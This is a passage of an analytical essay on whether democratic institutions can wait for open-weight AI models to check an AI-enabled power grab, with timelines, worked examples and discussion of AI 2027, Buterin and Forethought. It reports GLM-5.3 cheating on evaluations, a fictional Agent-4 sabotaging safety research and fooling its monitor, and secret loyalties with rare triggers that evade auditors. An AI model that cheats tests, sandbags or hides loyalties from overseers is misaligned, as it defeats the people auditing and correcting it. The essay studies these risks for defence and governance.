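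GLM-5.3 came much closer. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had verified at the time. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic and dated 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 as their example of models similarly capable to Mythos Preview, which they wrote "have now arrived". They also cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

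An open model with comparable results arrived about five months after Anthropic's announcement and roughly half a year after Anthropic's first known use of Mythos Preview. That was faster than people in the field had expected. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected other companies to need six to twelve months. In the same article, published after GLM-5.2's release, Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, says that no open-weight model is close to Mythos at building exploits.

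The match with Mythos Preview holds for building exploits, but the evidence is weaker for hacking as a whole. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, but level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. With the same lag, an open model would not match Mythos Preview on the whole index until October or November.

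GLM-5.3's scores may also be inflated, since a model that cheats can score higher than its skill deserves. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions in separate evaluations. Z.ai and Anthropic also had reasons to describe GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos, since Z.ai was promoting it and Anthropic was warning about releases without safeguards. CAISI had neither motive, which makes its assessment the most useful of the three.

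Open models had some of the capability from the start. In April the security company AISLE gave small open models the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its showcase bugs. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models it tested spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Results on another bug varied widely, and one model classified the faulty code as safe. AISLE sells this kind of bug-hunting, and it had already done the hard part of choosing which code to examine. Still, an auditor who knows which code to inspect may need much less than a frontier model.

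Meanwhile, the leading models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models completed a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every run they finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never completed it. AISI published these results in December, about three months after open models had come close to the level that leading models reached in April.

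### Why the next open model might not come

These lags come from a period when developers kept publishing strong open models. Nobody has promised to continue, and an institution that relies on open models arriving later has no contract to enforce if developers stop.

Some developers already withhold the weights of their best models. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers, although Alibaba publishes the weights of other models in the same family. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, in April 2026, only as a hosted model. Even Z.ai said, when it announced GLM-5.3, that it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. The safety argument for withholding weights gets stronger as models improve, so developers may be least willing to publish the models that would be most useful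 to an institution in a crisis.

The Chinese government could also restrict the release of open models. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, the open models closest to the frontier in these comparisons, are all Chinese. Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security, mentions emerging reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. It also quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, who said in November 2025 that companies publish weights to contribute to research and win acceptance abroad, and that it was necessary to be open "right now". A company that has won acceptance abroad has less need to give its models away. Parliaments in other countries would have no say in whether Beijing imposes controls or a company stops publishing its weights.

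The computing power needed for training may become a third obstacle. Epoch estimates that the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between four and six septillion calculations to train (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Its estimate is eleven to sixteen times higher for GPT-5 and around a hundred times higher for xAI's Grok 4, though it marks both of these figures as speculative. Open developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a small fraction of their computing power, which suggests that computing power is not yet decisive. They have managed this partly because they can learn from the leaders' released models, for instance by training on their answers. They could not do this with a secret model, so their lag behind it could be longer than any that researchers have measured.

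If releases stopped, institutions would keep the models they had already downloaded, but the gap would grow by a month every month. It is better to estimate the chance of having a comparable model by a given date than an average waiting time, because a comparable model might never arrive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that strong open releases continue, and a 70% chance that, if they do, one catches up within eight months. The chance of having a comparable model within eight months is then 56%. These figures are invented, but any realistic estimate has to put the chance that releases continue below 100%.

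### The hardware to run it, and the gap in computing power

Running a large open model mostly takes memory. At a common level of precision, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 397 billion parameters, the size of one of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, needs about 400 gigabytes for its weights alone. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes. Three chips would store the weights, and an eight-chip server would leave room for the working memory, which grows with the number of users and the length of their documents. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, such as Kimi K2 from 2025, nearly fill such a server. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the memory needed for the weights but reduces quality somewhat.

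Models of this kind use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word they produce (17 billion of 397 billion in the Qwen example). This makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests, but all of the parameters must still be held in memory. An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars. A national parliament could afford several, while a local newspaper or a small opposition party would have to rent.

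Even with the same model, an institution with one server is far behind a leader with many thousands. AISI estimates that one full run of GLM-5.2 on its range costs about $46 at Z.ai's own prices. An auditor with $100,000 could pay for about 2,200 such runs, while a company with $100 million could pay for more than two million.

How much this matters depends on the task. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate and attempts are independent, an attacker with enough computing power for one attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance rises to 65% with ten attempts and 96% with thirty. Repeated attempts would be harder on a real network, because failures can set off alarms, which AISI's simulation does not have. More computing power also helps within a single attempt. Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the 100 million tokens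 (words or pieces of words) that AISI allowed per run.

A gap in computing power hurts institutions much less when the amount of work is fixed, as it is in reading documents. If a legislature wants to check 20,000 military contracts for clauses that put weapons under one person's orders, a few servers can get through them, and a thousand times more computing power would only finish the job sooner. The gap hurts most when institutions are in a direct contest with the leader, such as defending a network.

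The leader can also improve a model, which most institutions can't do. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training on longer and more varied tasks. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, and about two months after that model's release, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two figures come from different testers, so the true gain may be smaller. Anyone with enough chips and skilled staff can do the same to a published model and keep the result private, so an open release that gives a parliament a better tool also gives a well-funded usurper a free starting point.

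### Fielding time

The organisations documented as putting new open models to use fastest already had the right people. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used it to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July. Hugging Face can't have had the model for more than a few weeks by then. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about five weeks after Z.ai announced it, so a specialised government body can get a new model into serious use in about a month.

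Project Glasswing took longer, even though its partners did not have to run Mythos Preview themselves. Anthropic expected the work to last many months and promised a first progress report after 90 days. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Courts and parliaments need more time because they have to get a budget approved, buy or rent servers, hire people who can run them, check the model for hidden loyalties, connect it to confidential records and teach lawyers and clerks when to distrust it. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, contrasts a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week, with a hospital, which cannot. A fair estimate is two weeks to two months for an organisation with its own engineers and hardware, and six to eighteen months for a public institution that starts with neither. The longer range is a judgement, because the documented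 cases all involve organisations with technical staff.

An institution can do most of this before the model it needs exists. If it already runs an older open model, it can adopt a new release by replacing the weights and repeating the tests. Dennison says the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around the model, which narrows down the code and points the model at the parts worth attacking. This supports starting early, because an institution that has built such software for its own work can keep most of it when a better model arrives.

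The total delay is the sum of the internal lead (one to six months), the open-weight lag (four to eight months) and the time an organisation needs to adopt the model. A prepared organisation would be using a comparable open model about six to sixteen months after the leader first used the capability, and an unprepared public institution after eleven months to more than two and a half years. The midpoints are about eleven months and a little under two years. The upper ends are unlikely, because every stage would have to take its longest time, but both ranges assume that open releases continue.

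By then the leader will have a better model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a leader who is six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as his opponents can, and one who is a year ahead, nearly six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, so the true ratios may be larger.

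## Comparing the two times, with worked examples

An institution can wait for an open model if the power grab's consolidation time is longer than the internal lead, the open-weight lag and the fielding time combined. Relying on open models can also work against a faster power grab when the defence needs much less capability than the attack, because an open model good enough for the defence may already exist when the attack begins.

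The count starts on the day the leader first uses the capability, and it assumes that the usurper starts then too. A usurper who waits six months gives his opponents six months to catch up with that capability, though he would probably attack with something newer. The count also assumes that the institution starts work on the open model as soon as it appears. A parliament that does nothing until it notices the power grab must count its whole fielding time from that day.

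### Three power grabs and a 13-month wait

If the internal lead is three months, the open-weight lag is four and fielding takes six, the wait is 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 months. These figures are illustrative and slightly favor waiting, since four months is at the short end of estimates for the lag and six months is fast for a public institution with no engineers or servers.

Suppose a president plans to hijack the AI systems that his army has already deployed. His hackers need two months to find the flaws and secure their access, and the open seizure of power takes only days. The legislature would have a comparable model running about 11 months after he had dissolved it. Better preparation would not be enough, because a legislature that could use an open model on the day of its release would still wait seven months, five months longer than the hackers need.

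A secret weapons build-up from nothing gives defenders more time. In the earlier invented example, the build-up took about 26 months with AI speeding up the design, and production filled only the last six. After 13 months the plotters would still be building factories, about seven months from making their first weapon. A legislature with a good model could use that time to compare building permits, machine imports and electricity contracts with what the company says it makes. But a company that already owns robot factories might need only three months to switch them to making drones, and then the model would come ten months too late.

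Even when backsliding is slow, an open model can arrive too late for some institutions. If an elected leader takes five years to remove the checks on his power, a model that becomes usable in month 13 arrives 47 months before he finishes. But each institution has its own, earlier deadline, and leaders on this route usually target the press and civil society first. If a friend of the leader buys a newspaper in month ten, the model won't help its reporters, however many years the courts stay independent. A leader who moved about as fast as Talon did in Benin might finish in 18 months. That would leave five months to use the model, and one slow parliamentary inquiry could take that long.

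### How far behind a delay leaves the defenders

Institutions that have time to wait for an open model will still be using an older model than the leader's. Once they have adopted one open model, they can switch to the next within weeks, so they will then trail the leader by little more than the internal lead plus the open-weight lag, which total seven months in the example.

How much seven months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR found that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and every four months after that.

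If this length doubles every T months, a leader who is d months ahead can handle tasks 2^(d/T) times as long. With a four-month doubling time, a seven-month lead gives 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. With a one-month doubling time, it gives 2^7, or 128. So if the leader's model can complete jobs that take a human expert 40 hours, the institution's model can complete 12-hour jobs in the first case and 19-minute jobs in the second.

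A model that can handle 12-hour tasks is still useful against one that can handle 40-hour tasks. An auditor can split a long investigation into 12-hour pieces and combine the results. If the pieces had to be 19 minutes long, planning the split would become most of the work. Nobody has observed a one-month doubling time, and it would probably require AI research to speed up sharply. Neither ratio gives the odds in a contest, since a model that handles tasks 3.4 times as long is not 3.4 times as likely to win.

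### Growth that preserves a lead and growth that widens it

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between rivals stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, even a small lead widens. His worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that multiplies what existing chips can do, because whoever found it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

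Suppose a leader's next three capability doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. At the start the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the rival. After nine months the ratio is 2, after ten and a half months it is 3, and two weeks later it is 4. The rival is still three months behind, so researchers who measure the open-weight lag in months could report no change while the capability ratio more than tripled.

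*AI 2027* contains a version of this with two leading companies. By August 2027 in the scenario, the Chinese company is only two months behind the American one, but AI makes the American company's research on algorithms 25 times as fast and the Chinese company's 10 times as fast. Each calendar month, the American company does research that would take 25 months without AI, and the Chinese company does research that would take 10, so the gap grows by 15 months' worth of research without AI.

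It is less clear that real growth has this shape. Growth did accelerate when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, and that change alone means a seven-month delay leaves an institution behind by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is about 60% of what self-sustaining acceleration would need. Acceleration could also end once a field has few advances left to find. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field that human researchers would have exhausted in five to ten years. AI that worked 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and after that rivals could catch up. This helps an institution only if it survives until rivals catch up, and a usurper may not need the advantage for longer than that.

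### The argument over open models in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and, in one of the two endings, superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) by that December. If a court had to wait 13 months for the March model, it would get it in April 2028, four months after superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are not confident of this pace and think 2027's progress could plausibly take up to five times as long. The nine months between the coder and superintelligence would then become 45, and the court would have the coder more than two and a half years before superintelligence.

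Open models barely appear in the scenario. Andrew Dickson (2025) objected to this in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, though he writes that the scenario never mentions them, and one sentence set in early 2026 does. He pointed out that strong open models already existed, that they trailed the best closed ones by only about a year, and that companies such as Meta were ideologically committed to publishing more. The first two points have held up well, since the lag has shortened to between four and eight months. The third has not, at least for Meta, which offered its Muse Spark model only in hosted form.

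Dickson was mainly concerned about misuse, but his exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, bears on whether institutions can wait. Dickson asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 when one with the same abilities wouldn't be worth mentioning in 2028, even though anyone might be able to download an equally capable model by then. Kokotajlo replied that by 2028 an army of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group that used an open model to build a biological weapon, and if they didn't, they would know how to limit the damage. He wrote that a year is a long time in AI at any pace, but that during an intelligence explosion a year's delay "means irrelevance".

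Dickson asked for surveys or research to support that claim. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on the speed of the takeoff, and cited the scenario's own supporting research on that speed. He added that he would not trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. This describes the evidence fairly, but it means that his conclusion is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If the doubling time holds steady at four months, a year's delay is a factor of 8, which is serious but leaves a weaker party with some useful capability. If the doubling time is one month, the factor is 4,096.

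His reply is also reassuring only if a legitimate government controls the army of superintelligences. If a usurper controls it, a parliament with a year-old open model is in the same position as the terrorists, and the same surveillance would find and stop it. So if his reply is a reason not to fear open models during an intelligence explosion, it is also a reason not to rely on them.

Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, reached this conclusion explicitly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He put open models one to two years behind the leading companies and expected the intelligence explosion to last about as long, so they could not be an effective check. With the shorter lag that researchers have measured since, an open model might arrive during a year-long explosion, but it would have only the abilities that the leader had near the start. Alexander also expected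 AI companies to release few new models during the explosion, because they would rather use their resources to go faster, and he expected fear of hacking to slow open releases. Either would delay open models further.

Competition, however, pushes the leading company to release models, even in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain releases one model after competitors match its previous one. In July 2027, after other companies publish systems that approach the coder it had in January, it releases a smaller version of its superhuman coder but keeps the full-strength version inside the company. An open model could therefore help parliament even if nobody there runs it, by giving the leading company a commercial reason to release something better.

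### Buterin's case for widely held defences

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is about a rogue AI that tries to kill everyone, not a human usurper, but it also asks whether many weaker parties can hold out against one stronger one. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters.

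His example from biology shows why such defences need not match the attacker's intelligence. Cleaner air might cut an airborne disease's transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these cut it 18-fold, enough to stop measles from spreading. A usurper who wants to govern a population has little use for a plague, so the principle matters more here than the example. An air filter works however clever the virus's designer was, provided that somebody installed it beforehand.

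Buterin is similarly hopeful about hacking. He concedes that an attacker who has the only superintelligent bug-finder will find many bugs in the short term. But if defenders have such tools too, software companies can find the bugs before they release the code. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. He also wants people to have their own AI advisers to protect them from an AI that is very good at persuasion. These advisers would run locally, be loyal to their users and be only slightly less capable than the persuasive AI. He thinks equipping everyone would take too long, but that equipping politicians, civil servants and some company staff may be enough, which is close to a proposal for prepositioning.

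He also says defence fails if one AI controls all the police and armed forces, can disable everyone else's defences at once, or controls public information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He concludes that defence is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead of everyone else, so the spread of technology matters for the balance of power. He calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

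Several critics responded when Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, republished the essay for discussion on the website LessWrong. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He had not yet read the essay, but he objected to the general idea that defensive AI will keep pace with harmful AI. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce. He added that even after COVID-19, governments did not stop the laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous or invest massively in fast defences. A capable model can be available for years without anyone building the defence it makes possible. His objection therefore concerns fielding time, which has no upper limit if nobody starts.

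Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the defences would work even if people built them. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and those AIs would have to invent the defensive technology. They could fail to produce whatever threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. He thought Buterin's picture needs many independent centres of power, which even hundreds of companies might not provide because they would all train AI with similar methods and data. This concern about independence also applies to a power grab by people. Open-weight developers learn partly from the leaders' models, so an institution could pick up some of the leader's influence through a model that the leader did not build.

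Both critics' objections are reasons to start building defences early, before any AI is dominant, because people may be slow to build them and a dominant AI may be able to sabotage them.

### Whether a six-month lead is too long

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier, and that nobody should assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. He also grants that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too big, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another during the intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making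 it trustworthy would take more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because it would take years for physical infrastructure to spread widely and for AI to take over. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading companies into one project, because there would then be no second-best AI to defend anyone.

Davidson and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different stages. Davidson's years of roll-out protect a country while it still has few robots and autonomous weapons, because a usurper who is six months ahead in software still has to build or buy hardware at roughly the ordinary pace. Once the army has deployed autonomous weapons widely, someone who can hijack them needs only weeks or months, so Kokotajlo's worry becomes the relevant one. A six-month delay that was tolerable when the army ordered the weapons could then be fatal.

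They may also disagree about how long the roll-out takes. Alexander notes that Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford to build it during the Second World War. *AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligent AI will achieve a comparable industrial conversion in about one year, though Alexander himself doubts this. An institution that waits 13 months for its model would have 23 months to spare if the roll-out takes three years, but would get the model a month too late if it takes one.

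Kokotajlo writes that even if France protected its power grid and networks against superintelligent hacking, it would still have to beat the robots and drones that the world's largest economies were producing. An AI adviser as good as the attacker's does not give a checking institution an army, so capable AI has to help the institution before the weapons exist, or help people who control weapons of their own.

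Lukas Finnveden suggested that the government could buy its military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. He doubted that this would be enough against misaligned superintelligences, which might collude and share the gains. Davidson answered that one of them could inform on the others and make a deal with humans. The arrangement looks stronger against a human usurper, because he would have to win over or subvert each supplier separately, and any one of them could expose him.

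### What a weaker model can defend

The delay matters less if the defensive task is easier than the attack. Suppose the attack takes a model that can handle 40-hour tasks, while the defence takes one that can handle five-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, the leader had the five-hour model three doublings, or a year, before the 40-hour one. Open models also reach five hours a year before they reach 40, which cuts the institution's wait from 13 months to one.

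In general, if the defence needs 1/r of the capability, the wait falls by T × log₂(r) months, where T is the doubling time in the period before the attack. The faster AI has been improving, the smaller this reduction. If capability had been doubling every month, the same easy task would shorten the wait by only three months, to ten.

Reading records is the best example of a defence that an older model can manage. The contracts, budgets and procurement rules that show whose orders a weapon obeys are already on file, and they don't change in response to the reader. An institution can also have people check each clause that the model flags. The usurper keeps some advantage, since he could use a stronger model to draft a clause that a weaker one overlooks. But most of what is on file predates the plot or comes from people who are not part of it.

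Patching known flaws is similar. A fixed flaw stays fixed against a stronger attacker, who has to find another. After AISLE showed them where to look, small open models recognised the FreeBSD bug that Mythos Preview had found, which suggests that confirming a flaw takes much less capability than finding one. Patching is slow for reasons other than capability. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* quotes Anthropic's warning that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI is likely to advance substantially within months. Early access to a stronger model helps because it produces a list of flaws that ordinary engineers can work through with weaker tools.

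Finding unknown flaws before the attacker does, or fighting off an intrusion in progress, requires a model much closer in capability to the attacker's, because both sides search the same code and the defender's model has to find what the attacker's finds. More computing power can make up part of the difference, but institutions usually have less of it too. One commenter on the same post, who identifies as a hacker, argued that a model that finds exploits becomes more destabilising the longer its owner keeps it private, because an exploit is most valuable while nobody else has it. By the same reasoning, a defender who gets the model a year later will get it after the attacker has used his best exploits.

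Buterin's locally run adviser probably falls between these cases. A weaker model can check whether a quoted statute exists and whether the figures in an emergency briefing add up. It would be much worse at recognising that a stronger system had chosen true statements to mislead. Kokotajlo also objects on practical grounds. He doubts that any company will have a slightly weaker AI that politicians could trust, since the nearest rivals will have been racing just as hard.

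*AI 2027* imagines a weaker AI supervising a stronger one. As Agent-4 improves, its predecessor Agent-3 finds it harder to oversee, because Agent-4 reasons in a form that Agent-3 cannot follow and knows how to look good to its monitor. Agent-3 does catch it, after noticing that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when someone adds random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been deliberately spoiling the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and executives who fear a rival two months behind can argue that it proves nothing. This is fiction, and Agent-3 has access to Agent-4's internals, which a court or newspaper would rarely get. Still, it suggests that a weaker system may be able to raise the alarm without being able to prove its case to people who would rather not believe it.

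### Which input changes the answer most

Throughout the table, the internal lead is three months and the open-weight lag is four months. Only the route and the fielding time vary. All the durations are illustrative.

| Power grab | Consolidation time | Fielding takes 1 month (wait of 8) | Fielding takes 6 months (wait of 13) | Fielding takes 18 months (wait of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking weapons already in service | 2 months | 6 months too late | 11 months too late | 23 months too late |
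| Weapons build-up, robot factories already running | 3 months | 5 months too late | 10 months too late | 22 months too late |
| Fast backsliding | 18 months | 10 months to spare | 5 months to spare | 7 months too late |
| Weapons build-up from nothing | 26 months | 18 months to spare | 13 months to spare | 1 month to spare |
| Slow backsliding | 60 months | 52 months to spare | 47 months to spare | 35 months to spare |

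Consolidation time affects the answer most. Waiting for open models fails on the two fastest routes however well the institution has prepared, and succeeds on the slowest even if the institution is badly organised. When consolidation takes roughly 8 to 25 months, the outcome depends on fielding time, which is also the input that institutions control. A parliament that worries mainly about fast backsliding might therefore gain more from hiring engineers now than from any agreement with an AI company.

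The open-weight lag matters less than either, though it gets most of the attention in public debate. If it fell from four months to two, no entry in the table would change from too late to in time. If it doubled to eight, only one entry would change from in time to too late, the build-up from nothing against an institution that takes 18 months to field a model. Even with no lag, open models would arrive too late to help against the hackers, who need two months, because the internal lead alone is three months.

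Waiting for an open model can work even when the model arrives late, if defence takes less capability than attack. Against the hackers, an institution that takes six months to field a model has to make up 11 months. With a four-month doubling time, waiting would still work if the defence needed less than about a seventh of the attack's capability, which is plausible for patching flaws that are already listed. With a one-month doubling time, waiting would work only if the defence needed less than a two-thousandth. Rapid progress therefore hurts defenders who wait, because it both increases the leader's advantage and leaves fewer tasks that an older model can do in time.

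All the margins in the table also depend on developers continuing to publish strong open models. If they stopped, an institution with 47 months to spare could notice and arrange another kind of access, but one with five months probably could not.

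## Choosing who gets which capability, and in what form

Where waiting for an open model would fail, institutions need capable AI before a power grab begins, and someone has to decide which capabilities each institution gets. A newspaper doesn't need a model that designs drones, for example, or a court one that breaks into networks. Forethought considers each capability separately and asks how the danger changes as more people gain access to it.

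### How the danger changes as access widens

Forethought compares coup risk, the chance that someone uses a capability to seize power, with proliferation risk, the chance that terrorists or a hostile state get hold of it. When only one actor has a dangerous capability, coup risk is very high, because nobody else can match what he does with it or perhaps even recognise it. When several trusted actors share the capability and watch one another, coup risk drops, and proliferation risk grows only by the chance that one of them leaks it. Publishing the capability ends exclusive access but also gives it to terrorists. Forethought thinks the added risk is negligible for most capabilities, so it would publish those and share the dangerous few only among several trusted actors.

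Withholding a capability from everyone, which looks like the safest option, works only if nobody can get around the guardrails. Technical staff at AI companies often retrain models for research, and this could produce a copy without guardrails. An executive who secretly obtained such a copy would be the only person with the capability, which is the outcome Forethought most wants to avoid.

The comparison ranks these arrangements without putting numbers on them, so a developer can't use it to decide whether ten holders are better than fifty. Counting holders can also mislead when one of them has most of the computing power.

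### Strategy, hacking, AI research and weapons

Forethought uses "strategy" to mean the general intellectual work of officials, lawyers and campaign managers, along with forecasting and persuasion. It would release these capabilities publicly wherever possible. It is unsure how far AI will outdo people at them, but it thinks one actor with exclusive access might win elections by landslides and choose every alliance well, while wide access is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a developer holds something back, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's own executives. These outsiders could include legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and allied governments. If they can't get that access, they should at least receive records of how others use the capability. Most checking institutions would gain more from strategic capabilities than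 from any other group of capabilities, since their daily work is reading, legal argument and investigation.

Forethought would give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure AI companies, the armed forces and the bodies that oversee AI companies, and share them more widely once these defenders have fixed the most important systems. The order matters because defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, so it is hard to build a rule into a model that allows defence and forbids attack. Forethought also wants several parties to monitor the defenders, so that nobody quietly keeps a flaw for later use, and good evidence that the model can't hack the monitoring system.

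AI research capabilities should go to employees on many teams, to auditors, and to public evaluation bodies such as AISI. No small group of executives should have much better research models than everyone else, or much more computing power to run them. Large training jobs deserve the closest review because they are the most likely to produce a model with a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Forethought suggests requiring more people to approve these jobs.

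Forethought would spread control over military capabilities rather than share the capabilities themselves widely. Both the legislature and the executive would oversee military research, even when the government does the work itself. Inspectors should judge a factory by what it could make, so a plant for general-purpose robots needs oversight if its owner could quickly switch it to weapons. Once autonomous weapons are in service, one option is to let each officer command only a small group of them, and another is to require several people to approve orders to a large group. Forethought also wants several suppliers, whose weapons run on AI from different developers, and an off-switch that works even if the AI doesn't behave as intended. A legislature can insist on all of this without having its own weapons model, but it needs the right to inspect and an AI capable of interpreting what the inspectors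 find.

### Why auditors may need AI close to the developer's own

A secret loyalty is hard to find by talking to the model. Suppose a model serves its secret master only in a situation that comes up once in ten million test conversations. An auditor who runs a million random conversations has about a 10% chance of triggering it, and would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. The person who planted the loyalty can easily make the trigger rarer, for instance by requiring a long password, and then no auditor could realistically run enough conversations to find it.

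So the auditor has to search the model's internals, training data and code, and if AI systems did most of the research, there may be far too much material for people to read. The developer's AI may also have disguised the loyalty, and it could test each disguise against any model the public can use, including the auditor's. This makes the task harder than checking procurement contracts, which are rarely written to deceive an AI. An auditor with a model a year behind might read all the material and still find no sign of the loyalty.

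Forethought expects the problem to be worst if one project is far ahead. That project would know more than any outsider about how to plant loyalties and how to detect them. It also couldn't credibly audit itself, because the AI systems doing the audit might have the same loyalties. If several developers have similar capabilities, an auditor can use one developer's research model to examine another's models. Auditors therefore depend on close competition between developers, while a parliamentary library does not.

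Some safeguards need no advanced AI. Straight after training, a developer can store a model's digital fingerprint in several places so that anyone can later check whether the model has been altered. This catches tampering after training but not a loyalty planted during it. Forethought also recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review the code.

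Another option is to make developers deposit their training data and code with an auditor as they go. The auditor could search the archive again each time a better model appeared. A secret loyalty probably takes one to several years to reach an army's weapons, so an auditor who gets a good enough model 13 months late might still find the loyalty before the weapons are in service. That delay would be too long if the army bought in a hurry, and the option also depends on the developer depositing everything, including the parts it most wants to hide.

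### Holders who are captured or who collude

Whoever decides who gets a capability gains power. Konwinski objects that a few companies have come to see themselves as governors of AI as well as its builders, and says that "good intentions are not a governance system". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons that would give university and independent researchers frontier-scale computing power. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. The commons would be a useful additional independent holder of advanced AI, but someone would still have to decide who gets the most dangerous capabilities.

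Governments already help decide who gets which AI capabilities. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos 5 model for all customers. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared the company to restore it to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). A president who planned to stay in power illegally could use the same authority to keep the model from his opponents.

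Having several holders protects against capture only if one event can't disable them all. Suppose there are five, and a usurper has a 30% chance of winning over or neutralising each. If the chances are independent, his chance of getting all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If there is also a 20% chance that a single act, such as dismissing every official his office appointed, removes all five at once, his chance rises to about 20%, and adding five more holders of the same kind barely lowers it.

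Every extra holder adds to the risk of a leak. To take an invented figure, if each has a 2% chance of letting the capability escape, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five holders, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. This is a reason to keep the list short and choose holders who owe their positions to different people. A minority party, a constitutional court, an auditor who reports to the legislature and an allied government would make a stronger group than twenty executive agencies.

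The holders' task also matters. If their job is to notice a plot and publish the evidence, one honest holder out of five is enough, so the usurper must capture all five. If their job is to approve military orders by majority vote, he needs to capture only three, and in the independent case above he succeeds about 16% of the time. Holders of approval rights therefore need to be chosen more carefully than holders of detection tools.

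Collusion is harder to guard against, because holders who share an interest may cooperate without pressure. For example, a president's party may control the legislature and want him to succeed. Forethought suggests including people from all the major parties. That helps as long as minority members get the same tools as the majority and can use them without the majority's permission.

### Four forms of early access

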